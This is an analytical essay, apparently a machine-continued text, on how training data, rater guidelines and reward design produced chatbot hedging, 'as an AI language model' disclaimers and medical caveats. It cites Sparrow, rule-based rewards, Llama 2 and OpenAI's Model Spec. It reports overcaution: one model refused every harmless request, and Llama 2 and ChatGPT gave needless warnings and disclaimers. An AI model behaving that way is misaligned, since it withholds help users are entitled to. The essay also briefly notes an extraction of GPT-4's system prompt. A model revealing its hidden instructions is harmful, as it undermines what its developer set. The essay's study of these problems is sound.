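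Pretraining also remains a possible source of InstructGPT's hedges, since Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3's base model already used more weakeners than strengtheners. Text-davinci-003 showed the opposite pattern, but this doesn't settle where InstructGPT's hedges came from. OpenAI could have changed its instructions in the meantime, and multiple-choice questions are a poor test of a habit of listing possible outcomes, as InstructGPT did when asked about a pumpkin.

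### Asking raters for well-placed doubt

A developer could avoid the ambiguity in "reward humility" by telling raters when doubt deserves credit. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a project on generating preference data, includes a template that does this. The annotator judges whether an answer's confidence "aligns with response correctness", and treats an answer without any expression of uncertainty as confident. Under the template, a good answer is either correct and confident or precise about where it might be wrong. Vague doubt gets less credit.

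An annotator following this template would have no reason to reward InstructGPT's hedges about the pumpkin, because the likely outcome was clear. The template might be less effective against evasive answers, since "it depends" is hard to call incorrect.

Spelling out the rule may matter more than it seems. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI answers with the features they actually reward, such as length, formatting and the language of refusal. Adding people's ratings of how much they valued various qualities did not improve predictions of which answers they would choose, while adding their concrete feedback on other conversations improved them slightly. The study looked at people's own priorities rather than a developer's instructions, but its findings suggest that a word like "humility" may be a poor guide to which sentences a rater will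 reward.

Telling annotators to reward confidence when it is justified works only if they know whether an answer is correct. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers flagged factual errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers, when the true rate was probably closer to a quarter. Under that instruction, they would have given most of those wrong answers full marks for justified confidence. Raters with an answer key or expertise in the subject could follow the same instruction and reward quite different answers.

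## The phrase "as an AI language model" and rules on self-description

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it listed the chatbot's habit of "restating that it's a language model trained by OpenAI" as a fault. The company blamed both this habit and the chatbot's long answers on biases in the training data and over-optimisation.

Neither the trainers' bias nor over-optimisation explains why ChatGPT used these particular words. The only bias OpenAI described was the trainers' preference for longer answers, and other words would also have made answers longer. Over-optimisation can make a phrase more common, but Shapira and colleagues' theorem implies that training on rewards can't spread a phrase that the starting model never produces. ChatGPT must have learned the phrase somewhere first, possibly because OpenAI told raters to write or reward it.

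The phrase is reasonable in some answers. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (2023) includes an example in which someone asked ChatGPT whether people should rely on its answers to make ethical decisions. It began, "As an AI language model, I am programmed to provide helpful and accurate information". Anyone who asks that question has good reason to want to know what is answering, unlike someone who asks about freezing bread.

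### The guidelines that OpenAI published

On 16 February 2023, after complaints that ChatGPT was politically biased, OpenAI published an excerpt from the guidelines it gave its raters, whom it called reviewers. The *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines* is dated July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release. In the accompanying post, OpenAI wrote that it was sharing only the part of the guidelines on political and controversial topics.

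The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reprints OpenAI's advice on "culture war" questions. The chatbot should offer to describe the viewpoints of people and movements and comply with most requests to write an argument for something, but it should not "affiliate with one side or the other" or "judge one group as good or bad". On causes that led to massive loss of life, such as slavery, it can describe historical arguments but shouldn't argue for them "from its own voice". Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, gives the wording for refusals. If a user asks for porn, the chatbot should respond "I can't answer that."

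None of these passages contains an instruction to use "as an AI language model" or to reward an answer for mentioning that the chatbot is an AI. The refusal wording doesn't include the phrase either. The passages therefore don't directly support the first of the four links, that the trait was requested in the instruction. The unpublished guidelines might have contained such a request, and staff could have made one at their weekly meetings with reviewers.

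OpenAI's guidance could still have led to the phrase indirectly. The post mentions an instruction to "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". A chatbot following it could politely decline to give an opinion on abortion by saying "as an AI, I don't have opinions". Many raters would probably prefer that reply to a bare "I can't answer that" because it gives a reason. ChatGPT would then have declined because of the instruction, but used that wording because raters preferred it.

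*AI in the Gray* (2023) reports that OpenAI's models became less likely overall to take direct positions on controversial topics. One would expect this if raters followed the instruction, though OpenAI also changed other things between models. The finding is also weak evidence about disclaimers, because a chatbot can avoid taking sides by describing several viewpoints, as the guidelines recommend, without mentioning that it is an AI.

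### A test on the guidelines' own example

In one example, OpenAI told reviewers that if a user asks for "an argument for using more fossil fuels", the chatbot should provide it "without qualifiers". *Response to OpenAI's How AI systems should behave, who gets to decide* (Boucher, 2023), published the day after OpenAI released this example, describes trying the same request. ChatGPT opened with "As an AI language model" and continued, "it is not within my programming to take a position on a controversial issue". It offered to give some of the arguments anyway, and ended with a warning about pollution, climate change and health.

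ChatGPT used the disclaimer on a request for which OpenAI had told reviewers it wanted no qualifiers. This counts against the idea that raters' instructions called for the phrase. But the reply closely follows the wording of OpenAI's other instruction, to avoid taking a position on controversial topics. The model may have learned that general rule and applied it too widely, since the user had asked for an argument, not the chatbot's own view.

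A single reply isn't enough evidence to settle this, because the expression is ordinary English and the resemblance could be a coincidence. According to Kopytoff, OpenAI also updated the guidelines in December 2022, based on what it had learned from the launch, so the model Boucher tested may have been trained on ratings made under a different version.

The word "programming" may be a small clue to where this wording came from. In its post, OpenAI explained that its models learn their behaviour from data and that nobody explicitly programs it. Yet both recorded replies refer to programming, so a rater concerned with accuracy would have had reason to mark them down. Robots in fiction often talk about their programming, so pretraining is a plausible source of the word. Raters might have let it pass because it fitted the intuitive idea of a helpful robot that Schulman described.

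### Sparrow's rules against posing as human

The clearest published case of guidance on self-description reaching a reward comes from another company. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's launch, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, presented Sparrow, a question-answering chatbot built at DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent. They wrote 23 short rules for it. Four of these concerned what they called self-anthropomorphism. Sparrow was not to

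- "pretend to have a body or be able to move in a body";
- "build a relationship to the user";
- "claim to have preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs"; or
- "pretend to have a human identity or life history".

A fifth rule, listed under misinformation, forbade Sparrow to claim that it had acted in the real world, for example by sending an email.

The researchers based the four rules on earlier work warning that people may rely too heavily on a system that seems human. They also suspected that, without such rules, raters might not penalise a chatbot for claiming to have a body or to have done something in the world. If they were right, raters' preferences alone would not produce a chatbot that avoids these claims, and someone would have to ask for that explicitly.

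None of the rules requires Sparrow to say that it is an AI. A chatbot could answer the question about frozen bread with "Yes, wrap it well" and obey all five. The rules matter when a user asks a personal question, such as which bread the chatbot likes best. It can't claim a favorite, and "I'm an AI, so I don't eat" is the easiest way to avoid doing so. Rules like these might therefore explain disclaimers in reply to personal questions, but they would cause disclaimers on other subjects only if the model applied them too widely.

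### How a judgment about one rule became a reward

Sparrow's raters did two jobs. In the first, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible replies. In the second, each rater saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it in conversation, and recorded whether it had.

Glaese and colleagues used data from the second job to train a rule reward model. They gave it a conversation and the text of one rule, and trained it to answer Yes or No to whether the chatbot had broken that rule. Unlike an ordinary comparison, this method preserved the rater's reason, because the wording of the rule was part of the model's input.

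During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's replies earned

reward = preference score + average rule score − length and formatting penalties.

The preference score came from the first job. Each rule score rose with the likelihood that Sparrow had obeyed the rule. The researchers put the two kinds of score on a common scale before adding them. The length penalty deducted a small amount for every token.

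They also used the reward models after training. Sparrow wrote eight candidate replies to each message and showed the user the one with the highest value of

P × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n).

Here P is the estimated probability that raters would prefer this reply to one with an average preference score, n is the number of rules, and each r is the estimated probability that Sparrow obeyed a particular rule.

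The rule score is spread over 23 rules, so each one has limited influence. Suppose a user asks Sparrow about its childhood. One candidate reply explains that it didn't have one. This reply obeys every rule and has an average preference score (P = 0.5), so its total is 0.5. Another reply tells a story about growing up in Leeds, and the rule model gives it only a 10% chance of obeying the rule on human identity. If the model gives it a 100% chance of obeying each of the other 22 rules, its rule score is 0.1^(1/23), or about 0.90. The story gets the higher total if its P is above about 0.55, so raters would only have to like it slightly more than an average reply.

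This could easily happen, because many of the raters who chose between replies had never done the task that involved rules. The researchers noted that these raters might have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it. Their preferences could therefore work against rules about self-description, even in a system designed to teach those rules.

### The effect of the rules on raters and on Sparrow

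Glaese and colleagues also compared two ways of instructing raters, using 1,078 conversations with an earlier version of the chatbot that was prompted but not trained on ratings. In 538 of them, the rater tried to make the chatbot break one specific rule. In the other 540, the rater tried to make it break a general rule against harmful statements, and the instructions listed the specific rules as examples.

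Raters were more likely to elicit a violation of a rule when that rule was their target. The difference was especially noticeable for the rule against financial advice, which raters given the whole list seldom seemed to think of. A rule in a long list evidently has less influence on what people do than the same rule on its own. This matters for any explanation that rests on one clause of a developer's guidelines, including the instruction to reward humility that OpenAI's researchers blamed for InstructGPT's hedging. But the result concerns what raters tried to provoke, and a clause might have a different effect on how they judge answers.

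Two raters then independently judged whether the chatbot had broken each rule in each conversation, and no rater judged more than five rules per conversation. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Precise wording gave more consistent ratings, with an alpha of 0.53 for whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule about harm and 0.37 for whether it had broken the general one.

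Judging each rule separately also helped the reward model. The researchers used the same ratings to train two models, one that read the rules and judged conversations against each of them, and one that judged only whether a conversation broke any rule. They then measured how reliably each model scored a rule-breaking conversation worse than a compliant one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rule-by-rule model scored 0.85 and the general one 0.77. With half the training data, they scored 0.81 and 0.69.

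Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. The test covered 18 of the 23 rules, including all five on self-description. Sparrow followed most of them better than the versions the researchers compared it with. The exceptions were the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, and medical and legal advice, so Sparrow apparently learned to follow the self-description rules better.

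The 8% does not show how much of the improvement came from the rule-by-rule ratings, but a separate experiment that trained several versions from the same starting model helps answer this. Rewarding only what raters preferred made the replies much more popular but also increased rule-breaking. Adding the rule scores to the reward reduced violations, as did adding adversarial conversations to the training material. Using both gave the lowest violation rate.

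Sparrow therefore provides some evidence for all four links. DeepMind wrote the rules, raters judged by them, a reward model learned to apply them, and the chatbot broke them less often when they counted toward its reward. But the last comparison added or removed the whole set of rules, so it can't isolate the effect of the rule about feelings or the one about human identity.

The researchers also measured only whether a chatbot posed as human too often, not whether it announced too often that it was an AI. A chatbot that opened every reply with "As an AI language model" would do very well on the rules about self-description, but other parts of the reward would count against it. Raters might find the phrase irritating, each disclaimer would add a few tokens, and another rule prohibited Sparrow from repeating itself unnecessarily. The rule model's input included the whole conversation, so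 it could in principle detect a tenth disclaimer that a rater judging a single message might miss. But the no-repetition rule was not among the 18 that raters tested.

### Other ways to learn the phrase

Like DeepMind, OpenAI had a chatbot that claimed to have done things it couldn't do, but OpenAI solved the problem by a different method. Schulman told Patel that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email. OpenAI collected examples, about 30 he recalled, in which the assistant explained that it lacked such an ability. These were enough to fix the problem even when mixed in with all the other data, and the model also began to acknowledge limits that the examples hadn't covered.

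Those 30 examples would have made up about 0.2% of the total if OpenAI had mixed them only with InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 demonstrations. A developer can evidently teach a chatbot to talk about its limits with very little text. If some of the examples began "As a language model, I can't", the model could have learned that opening along with the lesson and used both on new subjects. Schulman did not describe the examples' wording, so this is a guess. If it is right, OpenAI caused the phrase through its choice of training data, and raters needed no instruction to prefer it.

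Trainers may have helped to spread the phrase by accepting model-written suggestions that contained it, which then became demonstrations for the next version.

Customers' prompts are another possible source. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* classifies 8.4% of the customers' prompts in the reward model's training data as chat. A company building a support bot might well start its prompt with a sample exchange in which the assistant says something like "I am an AI created by OpenAI". Raters who compare the model's continuations then have reason to favor one that stays in character. Self-description would be appropriate in such a conversation, but the model might learn to use it elsewhere.

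A developer can also supply the words while the chatbot is in use. Most chatbots have a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's first message. Conitzer and Leben describe how Leben got GPT-4 to repeat its system prompt in December 2023. It began "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI". A year earlier, OpenAI had said that ChatGPT overused almost exactly this phrase. If ChatGPT had a similar system prompt at launch, those words came before every conversation. Anyone with access to the model could test this explanation by deleting the line and counting the disclaimers again, without new training or ratings. However, Leben's evidence is the model's own account of its instructions, and it dates from a year after the launch.

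Finally, the model may not have generated some of these replies. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) describes how developers often add guardrails that block a controversial question or return a canned answer such as "I am just a language model and cannot answer this question". An engineer could write such a sentence and have the software display it whenever a filter detected a sensitive topic. That doesn't seem to have happened in Boucher's test, where ChatGPT mentioned fossil fuels in its disclaimer and then answered the question.

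### Copying between chatbots

Raters can also bring in phrases from a competitor's chatbot. Schulman pointed out that someone hired for a labeling task might have a favorite chatbot do the work and paste in the result. He called this "unintentional distillation" and thought it might account for some of the similarity between different companies' chatbots. He was speculating, and gave no estimate of how often it happens.

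If a rater pastes in a ChatGPT answer that starts with "As an AI language model", the rater is only copying the phrase from one chatbot to another, but the developer's records will list the answer as a demonstration by a human rater. Someone who later searches the data for the phrase's origin could easily mistake this for evidence that raters liked it or that the guidelines encouraged it.

Some developers copy other companies' models on purpose. Schulman expected that smaller companies were training on those models' outputs to get started, or using the models as judges in place of human raters. He thought the larger companies probably weren't, because terms of service forbid it and it would hurt their pride.

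In December 2023, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, cited OpenAI's policy in replies. xAI had no reason to tell its raters to reward obedience to a competitor's rules, so Grok most likely learned this from text written by ChatGPT, which xAI either collected deliberately or took in with the rest of the web.

Cases like this make the phrase much weaker evidence of an instruction. Suppose a chatbot has a 90% chance of using the phrase if its developer told raters to reward it, and a 5% chance otherwise. Finding the phrase would then multiply the odds of an instruction by 0.90/0.05, or 18, so someone who had thought an instruction as likely as not should become about 95% sure of it. But if copying has raised the 5% to 60%, the multiplier is only 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, and the same person should be just 60% sure. These percentages are invented, but wider copying would weaken the evidence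 whatever the exact figures.

This argument is weaker for ChatGPT at launch. OpenAI finished training the underlying GPT-3.5 model in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, so that model can't have learned the phrase from ChatGPT conversations posted on the web. ChatGPT could still have learned it from text that OpenAI's earlier models suggested and trainers accepted. Even so, the first release is a better place to look for an instruction's effect than any later chatbot.

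The examples of the phrase described here date from 2022 and 2023, so they don't show how common it is in the models of 2025 and 2026, for which OpenAI has published rules on self-description in its Model Spec. Counting the phrase in newer models wouldn't show where each one got it either. Grok's replies could be traced to OpenAI because they named the company, but "as an AI language model" names no company, so a chatbot that copied the phrase looks the same as one whose raters asked for it.

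## Warnings and caveats in medical and other sensitive answers

Developers have often wanted chatbots to add caveats to medical, legal and financial answers. That makes it much easier to establish the first of the four links, that the instruction called for the trait, than it was for "as an AI language model". It is harder to explain why caveats also appear where nobody wanted them.

DeepMind's Sparrow, an early example, evidently learned to give caveats without reliably learning when to give them. Its rules covered medical, legal and financial advice, and Glaese and colleagues consulted an in-house legal expert when they wrote them. When a user with a fever and a bad cough asked about going into the office, Sparrow began "I'm not a doctor", then advised against going and suggested talking to a doctor. Another user asked what a sore eye could be. Sparrow replied that it wasn't a doctor, and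 added that it had been trained not to have opinions on political, social or religious issues. When the user asked instead what could cause a sore eye, it listed infection, injury and allergy. The participant judged that Sparrow had probably broken the rule on medical advice.

### Gaps in OpenAI's instructions

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe trouble OpenAI had with human ratings of sensitive answers. They write that raters may fall back on "personal biases" if the instructions are too vague, and that the resulting model may be overly cautious or judgmental. In one experiment, some raters ranking answers about self-harm favored those that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions.

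These raters were presumably trying to be helpful. The instructions didn't cover this situation, so the raters relied on their own idea of a good answer. A sentence in the instructions about users in other countries would probably have changed the ratings, so in a case like this, instructions and rater taste are not really rival explanations.

A second gap in the instructions had a larger effect. OpenAI told raters to collect diverse answers to each request but did not say how often the answers to a harmless request should include a refusal. Only a third of the data for harmless requests included a refusal as a bad example, so refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The first model trained on this data refused every harmless request in the test set, although the safety data made up only 1% of all comparisons. To fix this, the researchers replaced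 one of the weaker answers to each harmless request with one from a list of about 50 refusals.

The same thing could happen with caveats. If warnings appear in the comparisons mostly in good answers to dangerous questions, the reward model has few examples to show that a warning is out of place in an answer about freezing bread. The chatbot would then give too many warnings even if every rater followed the instructions perfectly.

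### Scoring style one statement at a time

Mu and colleagues addressed the problem by building into the reward the rules they would otherwise have given to raters.

1. The researchers break the desired behaviour into 21 short statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as that it contains an apology, judgmental language or a disclaimer.
2. For each type of request, they decide which statements should be true. An answer that urges the user to seek professional help is undesirable when the chatbot should simply refuse, as with a request for malicious code. When a user expresses a wish to self-harm, such encouragement is required and a disclaimer is desirable.
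3. A language model, the grader, reads the answer and responds yes or no to each statement. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1. The researchers refined the grader's prompts using 518 answers that they had labeled by hand.
4. A program gives each number a weight. It adjusts the weights on artificial examples, usually four answers per request ranging from ideal to unacceptable, until better answers outscore worse ones by a set margin.
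5. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot receives

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ,

where each φ is one of the grader's numbers (or a combination of several) and each w is its weight.

Suppose the ordinary reward model gives a short refusal a score of 0.2, and gives 0.6 to a longer one that urges the user to see a professional. If that statement has a weight of −2, and the grader gives it a probability of 0.02 for the short refusal and 0.95 for the long one, the totals are 0.16 and −1.3. The short refusal now wins, although the reward model preferred the other. (These scores are invented.)

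Unlike an ordinary comparison, this method gives each reason its own term, which a developer can change without collecting new ratings. Sparrow's rule scores had a similar purpose but came from a model trained on human judgments, whereas the new method depends on a capable grader. OpenAI's largest grader recognized disclaimers with 99% accuracy, compared with 43% for the smallest.

### Did the rules change the style?

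The style test used requests that called for a plain refusal. An ideal answer contained only a brief apology and a statement that the chatbot couldn't help, with no lecture or advice. The table shows how often medium-sized models gave an ideal answer after reinforcement learning.

| Safety training | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|
| None, only data on helpfulness | 0.0% |
| Outdated human safety data | 0.0% |
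| Outdated human safety data plus rules | 75.2% |
| Rules and artificial examples | 76.7% |
| Current human safety data | 93.8% |
| Current human safety data, cut to 518 answers | 1.2% |

Human ratings produced the best style, even though the test used the same true-or-false statements as the rule-based reward. The raters had detailed guidelines for scoring answers from 1 to 7, including, for example, an instruction to mark down overly wordy refusals. They had also spent several months labeling similar requests. So raters can teach a model a precise style if their instructions are precise enough.

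The outdated data may not supply the missing test of the fourth link, that the habit changes when the instruction changes. The ideal style rose from 0% with the old data to 93.8% with the new, and Mu and colleagues mention that safety data can become outdated as guidelines evolve. But they don't say how the guidelines had changed or how much old data there was. In the last row, even the current guidelines had almost no effect on style with only 518 answers, so a difference in quantity might explain the result.

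Adding rules to the outdated data raised the figure to 75.2% without any new ratings. This shows that a developer can override a style that the ratings did not correct, whatever caused that style.

In conversations about self-harm, OpenAI wanted its chatbot to gently encourage people to seek help, but written rules alone were not enough. The style of its answers was poor at first and improved when the researchers raised the share of these conversations in training. A rule apparently has little effect if the chatbot is seldom trained on the situations the rule covers.

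None of the 21 statements was about hedging, so the rule-based part of the reward could not discourage it. One test question asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The model trained with rules began by explaining that there was no "perfect" strategy, since success could depend on various factors, and the researchers labelled this answer ideal. The question invites some hedging, but the opening is very similar to InstructGPT's answer about the pumpkin.

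### Meta's instruction to explain the risks

Meta gave its Llama 2 annotators more explicit instructions. According to *Llama 2* (2023), a good answer to a risky prompt should first address any immediate safety concern, then explain the potential risks to the user, and finally give additional information if possible. The risks included "unqualified advice" on medical, financial and legal matters. Annotators writing demonstrations had to put harmlessness ahead of being informative or helpful when a prompt could lead to a problematic answer.

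This comes close to asking for caveats, and the model learned quickly. Early in development, its answers already addressed safety concerns and explained why a topic might be sensitive, often in more detail than the average annotator's. Meta therefore stopped collecting safety demonstrations after a few thousand and switched to comparisons, in which annotators chose the safest answer according to a set of guidelines. Meta trained a separate reward model on these choices.

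The researchers acknowledged that their safety training sometimes went too far, and that users might get "too many safety details". Yet in the final safety tests, the model broke the rules on unqualified advice relatively often, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional". A developer that wants caveats can end up with both too many and too few, and simply asking for more or fewer will fix one problem but worsen the other.

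Hosking and colleagues recorded Llama 2 giving warnings about sloe gin that closely resemble those Meta's guidelines called for. Meta wrote the guidelines for prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, so if they were the source of the warnings, the model applied them too widely.

An experiment by Meta supports this explanation. Meta trained six versions of a model on between 0% and 100% of its roughly 100,000 safety examples, while keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples in each. Average helpfulness, as scored by a reward model, stayed the same, but the researchers noticed that the versions trained on more safety data answered certain questions more conservatively. This is decent evidence that the safety data caused some of the caution, but Meta varied only the amount of data, not the wording of the instructions.

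Meta also trained Llama 2 to be cautious by a method that bypassed the annotators. It had the model answer risky prompts after a prefix such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", then trained it on those answers with the prefix removed. When the original answer was already good, the prefix often led the model to raise generic concerns instead. To limit this, Meta kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original. Some of Llama 2's unnecessary warnings may still have come from this prefix.

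### The decline in medical disclaimers

Later models, by contrast, seem to give fewer medical disclaimers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to 17 language models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. The questions came from common online searches, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. The researchers counted only statements indicating that the model was not a medical professional, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Advice to consult a doctor did not count.

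| Year of release | Models | Average rate of disclaimers | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% | 26.3% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% | 16.5% (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% | 57.2% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% | 2.1% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

The fall is large, but these averages make it look smoother than it was. If the 2024 figure is a simple mean of nine models, Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of it, and the other eight average only about 1.3%. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers tested all the models between February and April 2025, so that figure describes the version OpenAI was serving then, which may differ from what users saw in 2022.

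They also asked models to interpret 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and reported that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own results, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. A simple average over the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

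Other studies have found far more disclaimers. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 99% of answers contained a disclaimer or advice to see a professional, but that definition is much broader. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* counted only explicit statements that the model couldn't give formal medical advice or a diagnosis, and still found one in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays. GPT-4o's rate for Sharma and colleagues' mammograms was never above 11.7%, so definitions don't explain every discrepancy. The wording of the request probably matters a great deal. Newer models can be just as inconsistent. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a health disclaimer in every answer to text questions about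 back pain, but in none of their answers to questions with images.

### What the decline can show about instructions

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which design changes caused the decline, because developers don't publish how their safety features work. A company might have told raters to stop rewarding disclaimers, replaced raters with a model, or changed its policy for commercial reasons. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who suggests that companies may drop disclaimers to win users' trust and increase usage. Even when a company cuts caveats on purpose, as OpenAI did in a 2026 ChatGPT update, that doesn't explain why earlier models had them.

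On mammograms, GPT-4o's disclaimer rate fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in the August version and zero in the November version. These versions probably shared most of their pretraining, so the change more likely came from later training. That could mean new instructions, new ratings, a different reward or all of these.

The subjects on which a model gave disclaimers may be a better clue than the decline. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of answers about mental health and 0.3% of those about medication and drug interactions. A general preference among raters for cautious wording would be unlikely to produce this gap, since drug interactions can be dangerous. Sharma and colleagues suggest that company policies may prioritize emotionally sensitive subjects. This fits the example policy Mu and colleagues used in their experiments, under which answers about self-harm should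 include disclaimers, but that policy dates from 2024 and was not OpenAI's real one.

### Fewer needless warnings, or patients left unwarned?

Sharma and colleagues consider the decline dangerous. They want every medical answer to include a disclaimer suited to the seriousness of the case, because people may mistake fluent text for advice that a clinician has approved. Among the image models they tested, the more accurate ones gave fewer disclaimers. The researchers point out that even a highly accurate model can't replace professional advice, though one could argue that fewer disclaimers are appropriate for more accurate models.

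*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) gives some support to their concern. Its researchers examined 400 real health conversations from four countries and classed 128 as high-risk. In 56 of these, or 14% of all the conversations, ChatGPT answered beyond its scope without referring the user to a professional, or played down how serious or urgent the problem was. Only one researcher assigned the labels.

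These users lacked a referral, however, which Sharma and colleagues did not count as a disclaimer. Someone with chest pain cannot learn from "I am not a doctor" whether to call an ambulance. A chatbot could drop that sentence from every answer and still send urgent cases to hospital. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* reports that modern models are more likely than earlier ones to make explicit, urgent referrals when the case is urgent.

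The case for fewer disclaimers is strongest when they appear regardless of risk. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested whether disclaimers were more common on questions where the answers were more often harmful. DeepSeek R1's disclaimers had almost no correlation with harmful answers, so a patient could not have used them to judge when to distrust an answer. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, players could rely on expressions of doubt only because these always came with wrong answers.

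## OpenAI's Model Spec and the guidance against hedging and padding

Only excerpts of OpenAI's early rater instructions are public, such as the part on controversial topics from its July 2022 guidelines. In May 2024 the company began publishing a much fuller document, the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. By February 2025 the Spec included a sentence discouraging needless hedges, disclaimers and reminders that the model is an AI.

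It is hard to tell from the Model Spec whether guidance controls hedging and padding, even though its rule against them is public and has a known date. Raters now supply fewer of the judgments that train a chatbot, and the rule had been public for over a year when OpenAI announced in March 2026 that a new model gave fewer caveats.

### A first draft meant for raters

OpenAI intended its draft *Model Spec* (2024) as guidance for "researchers and data labelers" producing RLHF data. The company had not yet used it in that form, though it had based parts of it on documents already used for RLHF. The draft didn't mark which parts, so any given sentence may be an old rater instruction or a new idea.

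In its draft Model Spec, OpenAI listed considerations for both longer and shorter responses. Models should give "thorough and detailed responses that are informative and educational", and should write a whole email or program instead of a fragment. They should also avoid "uninformative or redundant text", which wastes the user's time and the developer's money. If the request for thoroughness came from older rater instructions, ChatGPT's trainers may have preferred long answers partly because OpenAI had asked for detail. But the draft appeared about eighteen months after ChatGPT's launch, and OpenAI could have written that line after the launch.

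On uncertainty, OpenAI wanted models to hedge when a question went beyond their knowledge, with phrases such as "I think" or "It might be". It ranked the possible outcomes:

confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer.

This ranking is much more precise than telling raters to reward humility. InstructGPT's answer about the pumpkin would rank below a more direct answer that was equally correct.

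The ranking does not settle when an unsure model should hedge, however. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model has a probability p of being right. Its expected scores are

- 4p for a plain answer,
- 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p for a hedged one, and
- 2 for no answer.

A plain answer scores best when p is above 0.5 and not answering scores best when p is below 0.5, so hedging is never the single best choice. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead of zero, a plain answer is worth 8p − 4, and hedging is best when p is between 0.5 and about 0.83. The outcomes are ranked in the same order in both cases, so two raters could agree with OpenAI's ranking and still reward very different amounts of hedging. OpenAI gave raters some guidance by asking for the level of hedging to reflect the harm a wrong answer could do.

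OpenAI also asked for caveats and disclaimers in the draft. On medical, legal and financial questions, the model was supposed to say briefly that it couldn't give regulated advice and, where appropriate, recommend consulting a professional. If a user pressed it to pick a side, it was supposed to remind them that its response didn't necessarily reflect its developer's view. These requests don't explain the phrase "as an AI language model", but they show that OpenAI planned to ask raters for disclaimers.

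OpenAI's announcement *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gives an example of how such a request might spread. A user who gets dizzy on standing up asks what is wrong. The ideal answer opens with "Dizziness can have many possible causes", describes the usual one, and recommends a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. The non-ideal answer is "You have orthostatic hypotension."

OpenAI had good medical reasons to prefer the first answer. But that answer is also more informative and much longer, at about a hundred words compared with four. Someone who learned only from this pair could conclude that good answers are hedged, cautious, long or informative. If raters had this example in their instructions, they might start to favor the same opening on questions with one obvious answer. The crowdworkers in *Don't Blame the Annotator* similarly picked up patterns from their examples,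 although they were writing items rather than judging them.

### The 2025 rule and its later versions

The February edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that models should avoid "excessive hedging", such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution", as well as needless disclaimers, repeated apologies and reminders such as "as a large language model". The first draft's rules had no such sentence. OpenAI's reasons were that these comments make conversations less efficient and that users may find them condescending. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* attributes the revision as a whole to outside feedback and OpenAI's own research.

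The April edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has the same three general principles as February's: help users, minimise harm and choose sensible defaults. The October edition repeats the sentence against hedging and adds more detailed advice on length.

| | May 2024 | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Hedge on questions beyond the model's knowledge, with more care when stakes are high | Express doubt when it would or should affect what the user does | As in February |
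| Length | Be thorough, but leave out redundant text | The same, and answer questions directly instead of listing facts | The same, with short answers for chat and simple factual questions |
| Needless caveats | Keep disclaimers on regulated advice concise | Avoid excessive hedging and disclaimers | As in February |
| Self-description | No general rule against AI reminders | Avoid reminders that the model is an AI | As in February |

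OpenAI's examples show that it objects to expressions of doubt only when they are misplaced. One example concerns hashes, strings of characters that a program calculates from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model can reasonably remember it, and OpenAI marks "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault even when the hash is right. Few models will have memorised the hash of "gremlin", so OpenAI wants the model to admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool.

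In another example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another when neither has confirmed it. An answer breaks the rule if it states a motive as fact or says little more than "it's hard to say". The compliant answer describes what reports suggest and notes that there is no confirmation.

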